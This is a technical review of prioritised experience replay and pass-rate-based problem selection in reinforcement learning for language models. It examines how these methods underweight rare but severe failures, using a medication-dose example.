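Few people, if any, seem to have applied Cobb and colleagues' objective to a large language model. Recent theoretical work, such as Plummer's, continues the loss-calibrated approach, but most applied work on language models accounts for the severity of errors after training. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) leaves the scoring model unchanged and sets a threshold on its output, treating a missed attack or harmful message as a critical failure and a blocked safe message as a lesser loss. *UtilityBench* (2026) evaluates models using unequal penalties for different errors, and finds that models that solve problems better do not reliably behave more responsibly.

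*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) compares recalibrating the probabilities of six pretrained hate speech detection models with fine-tuning the models further, at eleven decision thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Models with inaccurate probabilities did not necessarily make worse decisions. For example, if a model predicts a probability of 0.3 when the true probability is 0.6, the error doesn't change the decision at a threshold of 0.1, because both values are above it.

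*From Prediction to Decision* (2026) is the nearest counterpart to loss-calibrated training. It fine-tunes transformers, the type of network behind language models, on records of financial events. The training directly optimises expected utility for tasks such as fraud detection, with a KL penalty as an anchor. The paper compares this method with decision thresholds, class weights and oversampling, a comparison that is needed given Cobb and colleagues' results.

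The utility term needs a list of possible truths and a list of possible decisions, so it is as hard to apply to free text as a threshold is. The medication assistant's first stage has two of each, but a threshold on a reasonably accurate probability is enough there, and it avoids the utility term's tendency to reinforce whatever the network currently does.

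## Prioritised experience replay: training more often on surprising experience

Prioritised experience replay changes how often a reinforcement learner trains on each stored experience, whereas cost weights and utility terms change how much each error counts. The learner replays the experiences it predicted worst more often. In the method's first large test, in 2015, it roughly doubled the speed at which agents learned Atari games. But the priority score measures how surprising an experience is, not how much is at stake, so an agent can end up rarely replaying a disaster it already predicts while often replaying harmless noise. In several later studies, uniform sampling worked as well or better.

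### Storing, drawing and correcting

Schaul and colleagues added prioritised replay to the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to play Atari games from the screen image. The network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s. If the agent then receives the reward r and arrives in state s′, the TD error is

$$\delta = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{target}}(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

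$Q_{\text{target}}$ is the target network, an older copy of the network that the program refreshes only occasionally. This keeps the learning target from shifting at every update. Training repeats five steps:

1. Save each new transition (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer with the highest priority that any transition has had so far, so that it tends to come up soon.
2. Every few actions, draw a batch from the buffer, choosing transition i with probability $P(i)=p_i^{\alpha}/\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}$, where $p_i$ is its priority.
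3. Give each drawn transition the correction weight $w_i=\big(1/(N\,P(i))\big)^{\beta}$, where N is the number of transitions in the buffer.
4. Multiply each TD error by its correction weight and update the network.
5. Change the priority of each drawn transition to $|\delta_i|+\varepsilon$. The small constant ε gives even a transition with no error some chance of coming up again.

The exponent α sets how strongly sampling favours experiences with large errors. Sampling is uniform when α is 0 and proportional to the size of the error when α is 1. The exponent β sets how much the correction weights offset this preference.

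Suppose a buffer holds four transitions with errors of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and ε is negligible. With α = 0.6, the errors become 1, 0.251, 0.251 and 0.251, which sum to 1.754. The program therefore draws the first transition 57% of the time and each of the others 14% of the time. With β = 1, the correction weights are 0.44 for the first transition and 1.75 for each of the others. Multiplying each transition's probability by its weight gives 0.25, the same as under uniform sampling.

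| Sampling | Share of draws, first transition | Weight in the objective | Share of the expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 77% |
| Prioritised, β = 0 | 57% | 57% | 93% |
| Prioritised, β = 0.4 | 57% | 43% | 88% |
| Prioritised, β = 1 | 57% | 25% | 77% |

The last column assumes a squared-error loss, under which a larger error already produces a proportionally larger step. With full correction, the average update points the same way as under uniform sampling, but the mean squared step is about half as large. Schaul and colleagues also divide all the weights by the largest one, so no weight can enlarge a step. This makes the average update 43% smaller in this example.

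Recomputing every probability in a buffer of a million transitions would be slow, so the program stores the values $p_i^{\alpha}$ in a sum-tree, where each node holds the sum of the two nodes below it. For the four transitions, the bottom row holds 1, 0.251, 0.251 and 0.251, the next row holds 1.251 and 0.502, and the top node holds 1.754. To draw a transition, the program picks a random number between 0 and 1.754, say 1.3. This is more than the 1.251 in the left node, so the program subtracts 1.251 and moves to the right node with the remaining 0.049. This is less than the 0.251 in the next left node, so the program picks that node, which is the third transition. With a million transitions, drawing one or changing its priority takes about 20 such steps.

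A second version of the method ranks the transitions in the buffer from largest error to smallest and sets each one's priority to 1 divided by its rank. The transition with the largest error has priority 1, the second ½, and so on.

### Blind Cliffwalk and the Atari games

Schaul and colleagues first tested the idea in an artificial environment called Blind Cliffwalk. The agent has to pass through a row of states, each with one action that moves it forward and one that ends the episode. Only the final step forward earns a reward. The replay buffer contained the transitions from every possible sequence of actions. For 16 states, this gives 131,070 transitions, only one of which contains the reward. A learner that samples uniformly takes a long time to find that transition, and then has to update the values of the earlier states one step at a time. Both prioritised versions needed far fewer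 updates to learn the correct values, and the number of updates differed by several orders of magnitude between methods.

Falling off the cliff carries no penalty, so the test measures how quickly prioritising spreads the value of a rare success to earlier states. The effect of a rare penalty would spread less far. If the final step forward earned −1, the agent could avoid the penalty by choosing the other action. Q-learning values a state by its best action, so the earlier states would keep a value of 0.

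The Atari experiments used a buffer of a million transitions and trained on a batch of 32 after every fourth new transition, so each transition was replayed eight times on average. The table shows median scores across games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. Double DQN is a later version of DQN that overestimates values less.

| | DQN, by rank | Double DQN, by rank | Double DQN, by size of error |
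|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.5, falling to 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| β | 0 | 0.5, rising to 1 | 0.4, rising to 1 |
| Step size, relative to uniform replay | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Median score with uniform replay | 48% | 111% | 111% |
| Median score with prioritised replay | 106% | 113% | 128% |
| Games in which prioritised replay did better | 41 of 49 | 38 of 57 | 42 of 57 |

*Prioritized Experience Replay* cut the step size to a quarter because drawing large errors more often makes the typical gradient larger. The best-known result, the rise from 48% to 106%, came from an early version that had no correction weights and gradually returned to uniform sampling by lowering α to 0. The later versions improved less on a stronger baseline, but the one that draws by size of error matched Double DQN's best median score after 38% of the training time, and the rank version did so after 47%.

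These scores come from a single training run per game, and the effect varied widely between games. In Space Invaders, drawing experiences by size of error raised Double DQN's score from 191% to 693%. Replay can only repeat experiences the agent has already had, and in Montezuma's Revenge, where points require a long series of correct moves, every version stayed near 0%.

### Surprise and stakes

TD error has the same units as reward, so at first it reflects the stakes. Suppose a delivery robot loses 100 when it falls down a staircase, and its TD errors are usually about 1. Its first fall produces an error of about 100, and with α = 0.6 the program draws that transition about 16 times as often as a usual one. If stepping over the edge always ends in a fall, the network soon learns to predict the loss and, as in prioritised sweeping, the priority drops to almost nothing. A designer who wants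 the robot to keep training on transitions near staircases needs a priority that also depends on the size of the loss.

The priority also doesn't depend on whether a surprise was good or bad. Schaul and colleagues considered favouring outcomes that were better than expected, because there are many more ways for things to go wrong than right, but their preliminary tests were inconclusive. Anyone worried about accidents would want to favour outcomes that were worse than expected.

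The Atari results are weak evidence about unequal stakes, because the set-up removed most of the inequality. DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so gains of 10 and 1,000 points both count as 1. It clips TD errors to the same range. Schaul and colleagues expected the rank version to handle outliers better, and they suspected that the two versions performed alike because clipping had removed the outliers. Ranking also discards the size of the error. With α = 0.7, the top-ranked transition in a buffer of a million has about a 15% chance of appearing in each batch of 32, whether its error is 2 or 2,000.

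Surprise can be a reasonable proxy for rarity. In a small test on handwritten digits, Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 but left the test images balanced. A network trained on images sampled in proportion to their last error, without correcting for the uneven sampling, did almost as well as one trained with the loss on the rare digits multiplied by 100. The sampling method had no information about which digits were rare, but errors on them shrank more slowly, so it kept drawing them. It would have drawn them just as often if errors on them hadn't mattered.

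### How partial correction changes the objective

With β = 1, prioritised replay keeps the objective of uniform replay, but a lower β leaves part of the emphasis on surprising transitions in place. The equivalence that Fujimoto and colleagues proved shows how much when the program samples by size of error. If the loss is proportional to $|\delta|^{\tau}$, the expected update has the same direction as under uniform sampling with a loss proportional to

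$$|\delta|^{\,\tau+\alpha-\alpha\beta}$$

The sampling multiplies each gradient by $|\delta|^{\alpha}$, and the correction divides it by $|\delta|^{\alpha\beta}$. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the starting values in the Atari tests, a squared error effectively becomes a loss that grows as $|\delta|^{2.36}$ instead of $|\delta|^{2}$.

For example, suppose the robot has a shortcut past the staircase that gives a reward of 0 nine times out of ten and −100 the tenth time, so its true average value is −10. The table gives the estimate that minimises each loss when α = 0.6. The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that, which has the same effect on the gradient as clipping the TD error.

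| Correction | Estimate with squared error | Estimate with Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full (β = 1), or uniform replay | −10 | −0.1 |
| Partial (β = 0.4) | −16.6 | −0.7 |
| None (β = 0) | −20.2 | −2.5 |

With the squared error, incomplete correction makes the shortcut look worse than it is. It would make a one-in-ten chance of winning 100 look too attractive by the same amount, so the distortion does not reliably favour caution. Its size depends on two exponents, which Schaul and colleagues tuned for game scores rather than to reflect how much a fall should count. The distortion also shrinks during training as β rises to 1.

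With the Huber loss, every estimate is much too optimistic, and prioritising corrects this only slightly. If a safe detour carries a penalty of 5, the robot should take it, but any of the three Huber estimates would lead it to choose the shortcut. Dividing all rewards by 100 would solve the problem in this example, because the fall would then be within the range where the Huber loss is quadratic. Clipping the rewards would not solve it, because a fall would then count the same as a penalty of 1.

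Schaul and colleagues argue that a small bias matters little early in training, when the agent's behaviour and targets keep changing. They also tried fully correcting the bias from the start on a few games. The agent learned more slowly at first than without correction, but it was less likely to settle too early on a poor strategy, and on average it still did better than with uniform replay.

Fujimoto and colleagues' own version has no correction weights and adapts the sampling to the loss instead. It uses the Huber loss and sets the priority to the larger of $|\delta|^{\alpha}$ and 1, so transitions with absolute errors below 1 are all equally likely to be sampled. They also constructed a loss that produces the same expected update under uniform sampling, which lets researchers separate the effect of the sampling from that of the changed objective.

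On five simulated robot-control tasks, the adapted sampling and the uniformly sampled loss performed similarly, so the gains over the base algorithm came from the objective. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, the base algorithm scored about 6,440, ordinary prioritised replay 5,630, the adapted sampling 7,860 and the uniformly sampled loss 8,270. Sampling mattered more on ten Atari games, where the adapted sampling beat ordinary prioritised replay in nine games and the uniformly sampled loss did worse than ordinary prioritised replay in six.

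Both methods limit the influence of extreme values, which helps when they come from the network's own estimation errors but is a poor choice when they are real accidents. With α = 0.6, either method would give the shortcut a value of −2.5, a quarter of its true average value.

### Stale priorities and lost diversity

The program updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition, so most priorities in the buffer are out of date. Suppose the robot has learned about the staircase and the stored priority of its fall is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for a typical transition. Under uniform replay with the Atari settings, the program would replay the fall eight times on average before discarding it from the buffer. With α = 0.6, it would replay the fall about twice, with a 14% chance of never replaying it. If the network forgets the danger in the meantime, the stored priority stays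 low. Schaul and colleagues suggest a bonus that grows with the time since a transition was last replayed.

Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, recomputed every priority in the buffer at regular intervals, using a chain of 50 states with a reward only at the far end. Fresh priorities helped slightly when the learner kept a separate value for each state in a table, and not at all when it used a neural network. Outdated priorities therefore don't seem to be the method's main weakness, although a chain with one reward and no hazards doesn't test whether a learner forgets hazards.

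Lack of diversity causes more trouble. A program that always replayed the transition with the largest error would train repeatedly on a small part of its experience. Random draws and an α below 1 reduce this problem. So does dividing the total priority into equal ranges and drawing one transition from each. The same transition can still appear several times in a batch. Preventing such repeats helped Panahi and colleagues' table-based learner but made little difference with a neural network. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) reports better results from limiting repeats. Its combination of reshuffling with Fujimoto and colleagues' version of prioritised replay improved scores in eight of ten Atari games.

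With a neural network, training too often on one transition can also make the estimates for others less accurate. In the 50-state chain, a simple version of prioritised replay without correction weights made the value estimates worse early in training. Panahi and colleagues suggest this was probably because it replayed the rewarded transition so often that the network overestimated the neighbouring states as well. The errors for those states then grew, which raised their priorities, and the overestimate spread along the chain. Refreshing the target network less often reduced the problem but also slowed the spread of correct values, so prioritised replay had only a small advantage over uniform replay.

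*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of diversity using methods that favour recent transitions instead of surprising ones. It compared three samplers whose draws were equally recent on average but differed in diversity. The most diverse sampler, whose draws were as varied as uniform draws from about 400,000 transitions, scored 12.9% higher on a measure of learning speed than uniform replay from a buffer of a million. The sampler with the diversity of 300,000 transitions scored 4.6% higher, and the one with the diversity of 200,000 scored 41.4% lower.

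### Reducible loss

Random outcomes in replay resemble wrong labels in supervised learning, because training cannot remove the errors they cause. In *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss*, Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022) built a 7-by-7 grid with a reward of 2 in the far corner and, near the centre, a square with a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary prioritised replay kept sampling transitions into the random square and failed to solve the task with limited experience, while uniform replay did better.

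Their remedy adapts the reducible loss that Mindermann and colleagues developed for supervised learning. The original rule looks for the example that would most improve predictions on held-out data if the model trained on it next. Let D be the data the model has already trained on, H the held-out data and (x, y) a candidate example. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(H\mid D,(x,y))=\log p(H\mid D)+\log p(y\mid x,D,H)-\log p(y\mid x,D)$$

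The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. Since the loss is the negative log probability, the best candidate is the one with the largest value of

$$L(y\mid x;\,D)-L(y\mid x;\,D,H)$$

The second term requires a second model trained on both sets of data. Retraining it after every step would take too long, so Mindermann and colleagues use the model described earlier, which was trained only on the held-out data. The current model then scores a large random batch and trains on the top-scoring tenth. With all these shortcuts in place, the ranking of examples had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking from a much more exact calculation.

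The rule still worked well on Clothing-1M, a set of a million clothing photographs from the web with many wrong labels. It matched the best accuracy of uniform sampling in 2 passes through the data instead of about 30, and it finished at 72% accuracy compared with 70%. Averaged over several kinds of network, it needed 18 times fewer steps. The saving in computation was smaller, at 2.7 times, because the model has to score ten candidates for each one it trains on. *No Train No Gain* (2023), a re-examination of efficient training methods for language models, counts this scoring against the training budget in its main comparison, but not the computation for the second model, which many training runs can share.

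Mindermann and colleagues apply no correction weights, so their rule changes the training objective as well as the speed of training. They accept this bias because it can improve accuracy on new data.

A reinforcement learner has no fixed set of held-out data, since its experience changes with its behaviour, so Sujit and colleagues use the target network in place of the second model. The priority is the current network's loss minus the target network's loss, with negative values set to zero and a small constant added. A transition with a random reward gets a low priority if both networks predict it equally badly, because the difference is zero. The priority is high if the current network has become worse at predicting a transition that the target network, an older copy, still predicts well.

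This score can't distinguish noise from a danger that is new to both networks. When the delivery robot first falls, neither network predicts the loss of 100, so the difference is 100² − 100², or zero. The fall enters the buffer with the highest priority, but after one replay its priority drops to the minimum. If the current network then gets better at predicting the fall, the difference becomes negative and the priority stays at the minimum. The method is good at preventing forgetting, but it doesn't concentrate training on new disasters.

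The reducible-loss version nevertheless did well on standard tests. It beat both uniform and ordinary prioritised replay in six of nine simulated control tasks. On three further control tasks, ordinary prioritised replay tended to do worse than uniform replay, while the reducible-loss version did better than both. After training on a task with a running four-legged robot, the average prediction loss was 0.62 with uniform replay, 2.24 with prioritised replay and 0.35 with reducible loss. In a task with a running cheetah, however, the reducible-loss version had the highest loss of the three.

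### Information gain as a priority

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, estimate the noise directly. Their agent has ten output heads, each of which predicts a range of possible returns instead of a single value. The spread of returns in the heads' average prediction measures the noise, A. The learnable part, E, combines the disagreement among the heads with the squared distance between their average prediction and the learning target. The priority is

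$$p=\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{E}{A}\right)$$

This is the information gain, the amount by which one new observation reduces uncertainty about an average when both the uncertainty and the noise follow bell curves. A very noisy observation reveals much less about the average, so if two transitions both have E = 1, one with A = 1 has a priority of 0.35 and one with A = 100 has a priority of 0.005. Dividing E by A is necessary because each learning target includes one random outcome, which leaves some noise in E.

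Carrasco-Davis and colleagues first tested prioritising by information gain on five options that each had an average reward of 2, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. Even after an agent has learned all five averages, the typical TD error for the noisiest option is 21 times that for the steadiest. Sampling by TD error therefore concentrated on the noisiest option and produced less accurate estimates. Sampling by information gain did almost as well as sampling by each estimate's true distance from the right answer, which a real agent couldn't know.

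On 57 Atari games, with three runs each, the new method had a higher median score than the alternatives throughout training. One alternative had the same ten heads but used TD error as the priority, so the extra heads alone don't explain the gain. The new method did worse in some games, including Breakout and Krull. In a timing test on Pong, the extra heads increased the time per iteration by 12% on a GPU and 60% on a CPU.

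Information gain also shrinks differences in stakes. Suppose the robot has learned that the shortcut's average penalty is 10, with a variance of 900, and all ten heads agree. When it falls, the TD error is 90, but the priority is only ½ log(1 + 8,100/900), or about 1.15. An ordinary transition with an error of 1 and a noise variance of 1 has a priority of 0.35. With α = 1, the fall is therefore about 3 times as likely to be sampled as the ordinary transition, whereas sampling by TD error would make it 90 times as likely. The smaller ratio is sensible if the aim is to learn average values, because one more fall tells the robot little about an average it already knows.

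### When uniform replay does as well

Panahi and colleagues found that prioritised replay helped more with estimating values than with choosing actions. When a learner only had to estimate how good each state of the chain was under random behaviour, all the prioritised versions learned faster than uniform replay if they stored the values in a table. When it had to find the best actions in the same chain, uniform replay beat the simpler prioritised versions and tied with Schaul and colleagues' version. With neural networks, 50 runs per method weren't enough to show a clear difference. Prioritised replay also didn't speed up learning on four standard control problems.

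The amount of replay explains some of the disagreement between studies. Korniak and colleagues varied how many stored transitions the learner trained on for each new one it collected. When that number was high, sampling that favoured recent transitions performed about the same as uniform sampling, since even uniform draws covered most recent experience. The advantage of favouring recent transitions grew as the number fell, and ordinary prioritised replay followed a similar pattern. The choice of sampler therefore matters most when an agent collects experience faster than it can learn from it, as in large parallel simulations. If each transition is drawn only 0.5 times on average, uniform replay has a 61% chance of never using a given accident. But Korniak and colleagues found that maintaining the priority tree added considerably to the running time, while sampling by recency added almost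 nothing.

Cliffworld, one of Panahi and colleagues' control problems, comes closest to a test with rare disasters. The agent must cross a grid beside a cliff, and falling off brings a large penalty. On average, no prioritised method learned faster than uniform replay, but plots of the 100 individual runs differed in stability. Agents with uniform replay sometimes collapsed to very poor performance even late in training, and those with ordinary prioritised replay did so to a lesser extent. The most stable agents used a priority based on the expected TD error, which a second estimator learns by averaging out the noise in individual errors. The evidence is only suggestive, because Panahi and colleagues judged stability from the plots rather than by counting collapses, and the grid is tiny.

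## Choosing problems by pass rate when training language models

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In 2026 several groups adapted prioritised replay to this setting by ranking whole problems or whole attempts instead of single steps. Most of these methods favour problems that the model solves about half the time, which often speeds up early training. They also set aside problems that the model almost always solves, regardless of how harmful its remaining failures would be.

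### How GRPO scores a group of answers

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The share of correct answers, p, is the model's pass rate on that problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - p$$

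The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If six of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.75. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

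Baroian and Berger point out in *Prompt Replay* (2026) that generating answers takes most of the computing time in this kind of training. Groups of answers that all get the same reward waste that time, so there is a strong incentive to predict which problems will give mixed rewards.

### Ranking problems by p(1 − p)

Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, measures how much a problem can contribute by its average squared advantage. Of N answers, Np are correct and have an advantage of 1 − p, and N(1 − p) are wrong and have an advantage of −p. The average is therefore

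$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i^2 = p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This priority peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are correct and falls to zero when all or none are. With eight answers, it is 0.19 when six are correct and 0.11 when seven are.

Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by their standard deviation, which makes the average squared advantage the same for every group with mixed results. Problems then differ in how likely they are to produce a mixed group, a probability that *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives as $1-p^N-(1-p)^N$. With eight answers, this is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, and 34% at 5% or 95%. Both versions of GRPO therefore favour problems of medium difficulty.

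Fatemi's program keeps the problems in a heap, a tree in which no problem has a higher priority than the one above it. At each step it removes the problems with the highest priorities, generates answers, updates the model, recalculates the priorities and puts the problems back. An untried problem has no pass rate, so Fatemi gives it a priority of 0.2, and so problems with three, four or five correct answers out of eight are chosen before untried ones.

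A problem with a priority of zero would stay at the bottom of the heap permanently, so the program moves it to one of two separate pools, one for solved problems and one for unsolved ones. Every ten steps, it retests one solved and three unsolved problems, starting with those it tested longest ago, and returns any with mixed results to the heap. One batch in eight is drawn at random from the heap.

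Fatemi tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 mathematics problems. In each of the 250 steps, the model generated eight answers to each of four problems, so uniform sampling covered the whole set once. Prioritised sampling scored higher than uniform sampling at almost every check on two sets of competition problems. In longer runs, though, its scores fluctuated without improving much. More than 600 problems were never selected, because prioritised sampling kept selecting a few hundred that the model could partly solve. Fatemi describes the experiment as a proof of concept and didn't repeat it with different random seeds. No problem reached the solved pool, so the experiment didn't test the safeguard against forgetting.

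Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, tested a way of rechecking problems that the model has already solved. Their program queues some of the problems that the model has just solved in every attempt. Every fifth step, it fills a tenth of the batch from the queue, and the model answers those problems again. A problem leaves the queue if all the new answers are correct and goes to the back if any are wrong. On eight benchmarks of questions about images, this raised GRPO's average score from 60.3 to 64.1 without increasing the number of answers per step.

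In 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%), the model gave at least one wrong answer. Qin and colleagues interpret this as partial forgetting, but the model may never have fully solved some of these problems. If its pass rate on a problem stays at 97%, a group of eight answers still has a 22% chance of containing a mistake. Their comparison of early and late reviews of the same problems is better evidence of forgetting. As they increased the delay before review from 5 steps to 40, the model's performance fell further behind its performance with immediate review.

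### Prompt Replay, HeaPA and freshness-aware replay

Three other methods from 2026 differ from Fatemi's in what they store and how they keep it up to date.

| Method | What it stores | What it favours | How it handles outdated data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatemi's heap | Problems and pass rates | High p(1 − p) | Recalculates after each use; retests both pools | Better scores over 250 steps |
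| Prompt Replay | Problems with pass rates from 25% to 75% | Pass rates nearest 50% | Writes new answers; limits reuse | Faster early gains, no lasting advantage |
| HeaPA | Problems, including new ones the model writes | Scores near the boundary between harder and easier problems | Writes new answers; refreshes scores before reuse | Average score up from 46.5 to 51.1 |
| Freshness-aware replay | Complete attempts | Large rewards, recent attempts | Lowers priority with age | Search-task success up from 51% to 74% |

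Prompt Replay ranks problems by the distance |p − 0.5|. This gives the same order as Fatemi's priority, because p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)². Up to three quarters of each batch comes from the stored problems. The program waits at least ten steps before reusing a problem, and reuses each one at most 15 times. Baroian and Berger found that Llama and Qwen3 models improved faster early on, especially where the training problems were hard for the model, but ordinary training caught up. In two of the three comparisons, a longer run of ordinary training levelled off about 2 points higher. They suspect their settings repeated problems too aggressively.

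HeaPA, the method in *HEAPA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), splits its problems into a harder and an easier heap and draws from the boundary between them. The boundary depends on how the model scores on the other problems, so it needn't lie at a pass rate of 50%. The model also writes variations on its training problems, and a second model supplies their answers. After the model trains on a problem, HeaPA moves it to an archive. Before returning the problem, HeaPA blends its old score with the scores of its variations, so that a family of similar problems doesn't dominate the next batches.

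The rise from 46.5 to 51.1 is an average over seven benchmarks, and repeating the training with three random seeds gave a similar difference. HeaPA also reached ordinary GRPO's final score with less computation at all four sizes of Qwen3 model tested. It added 2.1% to the time per step, and the answering model, running in parallel, used time equal to another 13.1% of the main training run. But drawing from the boundary without the other parts of the method made little difference, raising the average score in two of four comparisons and lowering it in the other two. Another method that chose problems of intermediate difficulty from a fixed set scored 50.3. So the details of selection matter a good deal, even among methods that aim for the same kind of problem.

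Freshness-aware replay is closer to the original method for Atari games because it trains again on old attempts instead of writing new answers. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, give each stored attempt the priority

$$(|r|+\varepsilon)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

where r is its reward, ε a small constant, Δ its age in training steps and τ usually 500. The priority halves about every 350 steps, because an attempt by an older version of the model becomes a poor guide to what the current version would do. Without this decay, prioritised replay did worse than no replay on all seven main tasks. On the search task, for instance, the success rate was 34% without the decay, 51% with no replay and 74% with the decay. The comparison has no version that replays attempts at random with the same decay, so it can't show how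 much the reward-based ranking contributed. On school mathematics problems that the model already solved more than 93% of the time, replay made no clear difference.

Other results give reason for caution about these gains. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compared eight methods of selecting or reweighting problems with uniform sampling, keeping the rest of the GRPO training the same. None clearly beat uniform sampling on a Qwen base model. The methods' average scores differed by 0.97 points, whereas GRPO itself had added 7.76. Baroian and Berger found that a small Qwen2.5-Math model did as well when trained on the same 32 problems at every step as when trained on 13,000. They discarded their results for that model because earlier research had shown that Qwen2.5 models can improve even with random rewards. Fatemi's experiment and HeaPA's main tests both used Qwen2.5 models, though this concern applies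 less to HeaPA's gains on Qwen3.

Pass rates based on a few answers are also unreliable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) finds that repeated evaluations with 8 to 16 answers per problem agree on difficulty labels only 63% to 73% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement would take an estimated 242 answers per problem.

### What happens to rare failures

Suppose one training problem asks the medication assistant to calculate the largest safe dose of a drug, and the model answers correctly 99.99% of the time. This is realistic, since *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates error rates of around 0.1% to 0.01% for models on tasks they have nearly mastered. If patients ask the question a million times, about 100 answers will give a wrong dose.

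The table shows how Fatemi's priority changes as the pass rate approaches 100%.

| True pass rate | Priority p(1 − p) | Times below the maximum | Chance of mixed results in eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 2.8 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 250 | 0.8% |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 2,500 | 0.08% |

Even a priority 2,500 times below the maximum is optimistic, because it is calculated from the true pass rate, and the program has only an estimate from eight answers. In 99.92% of groups, all eight answers to the dose problem will be correct, so the program will estimate a pass rate of 100%, set the priority to zero and treat the problem as solved.

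Retesting is unlikely to correct this. If the solved pool holds 1,000 problems and the program retests one every ten steps, the dose problem is retested once in 10,000 steps. A failure would take 1,250 retests on average to appear, or 12.5 million training steps. Qin and colleagues' queue reviews problems much sooner, but the dose problem would pass its first review 99.92% of the time and leave the queue. Their method is better suited to catching a larger decline, since a single review would have a 57% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate to 90%.

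Neglecting the dose problem is reasonable when all failures are equally serious. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation increases the average pass rate, and eliminating the last failures on the dose problem would raise that problem's pass rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Even before any problems are selected, the algorithm gives little weight to those the model almost always solves. *MCPO* (2026) observes that GRPO's implicit weight on a problem shrinks as accuracy on it rises above 50%, which makes partly learned knowledge harder to consolidate.

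Selection by pass rate reduces that weight again. Fatemi suggests drawing problems in proportion to p(1 − p), as an alternative to always taking those with the highest value. The dose problem would then be drawn 2,500 times less often than one the model solves half the time. Its expected update on each draw would also be smaller by a similar factor, making its overall influence about 6 million times smaller. *DARE* (2026) keeps easy problems in training to reduce forgetting, but it also draws them less often. At one setting of its formula, the probabilities are again proportional to p(1 − p).

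### Adding a cost multiplier

The obvious change is to multiply the priority by the cost of a failure, c:

$$\omega = c\,p(1-p)$$

With the true pass rate of 99.99% and a cost of 1,000, the dose problem's priority rises to 0.1, about the same as that of an ordinary problem with a cost of 1 and a pass rate of 89%. At a cost of 2,500, its priority equals that of an ordinary problem with a pass rate of 50%, which is the highest an ordinary problem can have. At 10,000, it is four times that maximum. These figures are calculated from the formula, and none of the experiments with the four methods gave different problems different costs.

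The multiplier works only if at least one sampled answer is wrong. When all eight answers are correct, the estimated priority is c × 1 × 0, which is zero for any cost. When one of the eight is wrong, a cost of 1,000 makes the priority 109 and moves the problem to the top of the heap. The program soon draws it again, but the next eight answers are almost certain to be correct, and the problem returns to the solved pool. Averaging the pass rate over several groups of answers would keep the problem in the heap for longer.

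If the designers instead kept the dose problem permanently at the top, the model would still fail only once in every 10,000 answers, and about 1,249 of every 1,250 groups would contain only correct answers. A larger penalty for wrong answers would not affect those groups, because their rewards would still be identical and their advantages zero. The model would therefore spend much more time on the problem but learn from it very rarely.

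When a failure does appear, dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel out the size of its penalty. If one answer in eight is wrong, its advantage is about −2.5 whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor as the gap between the rewards. To make a serious failure count for more in these versions of GRPO, designers would have to apply the cost weight after the division.

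Freshness-aware replay treats severe errors differently because it uses the size of the reward as the priority. With rewards of 1 and 0, it replays successes and almost never replays failures. If a disastrous answer had a reward of −100, its priority would start at 100 times that of a new success and stay above it for about 2,300 steps. The method could then train on one observed disaster many times. Ma and colleagues' closest test of this uses a simple grid beside a cliff, where each fall has a penalty of 100. All the methods learned the safe route, and replay made training temporarily less stable. The test provides little evidence about rare disasters, since an untrained agent has many chances to fall.

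### Restarting from a known failure

Another way to use a rare failure is to make it easier to repeat. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, keep the opening of a wrong answer and have the model continue from there. They cut the wrong answer at a point from which the model's pass rate is about 50%, so groups of answers usually contain both successes and failures.

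Kim and colleagues tested this with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 7,500 mathematics problems, generating 128 answers to each. The model made between one and seven mistakes on 2,147 of the problems. Ordinary training on these raised its average score on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 40.7%, while training from the misleading openings raised it to 44.5%. Training on an equal number of new problems with pass rates near 50% raised it to 44.0%. This showed that nearly solved problems can still be useful for training when the model starts from openings that make failures more likely.

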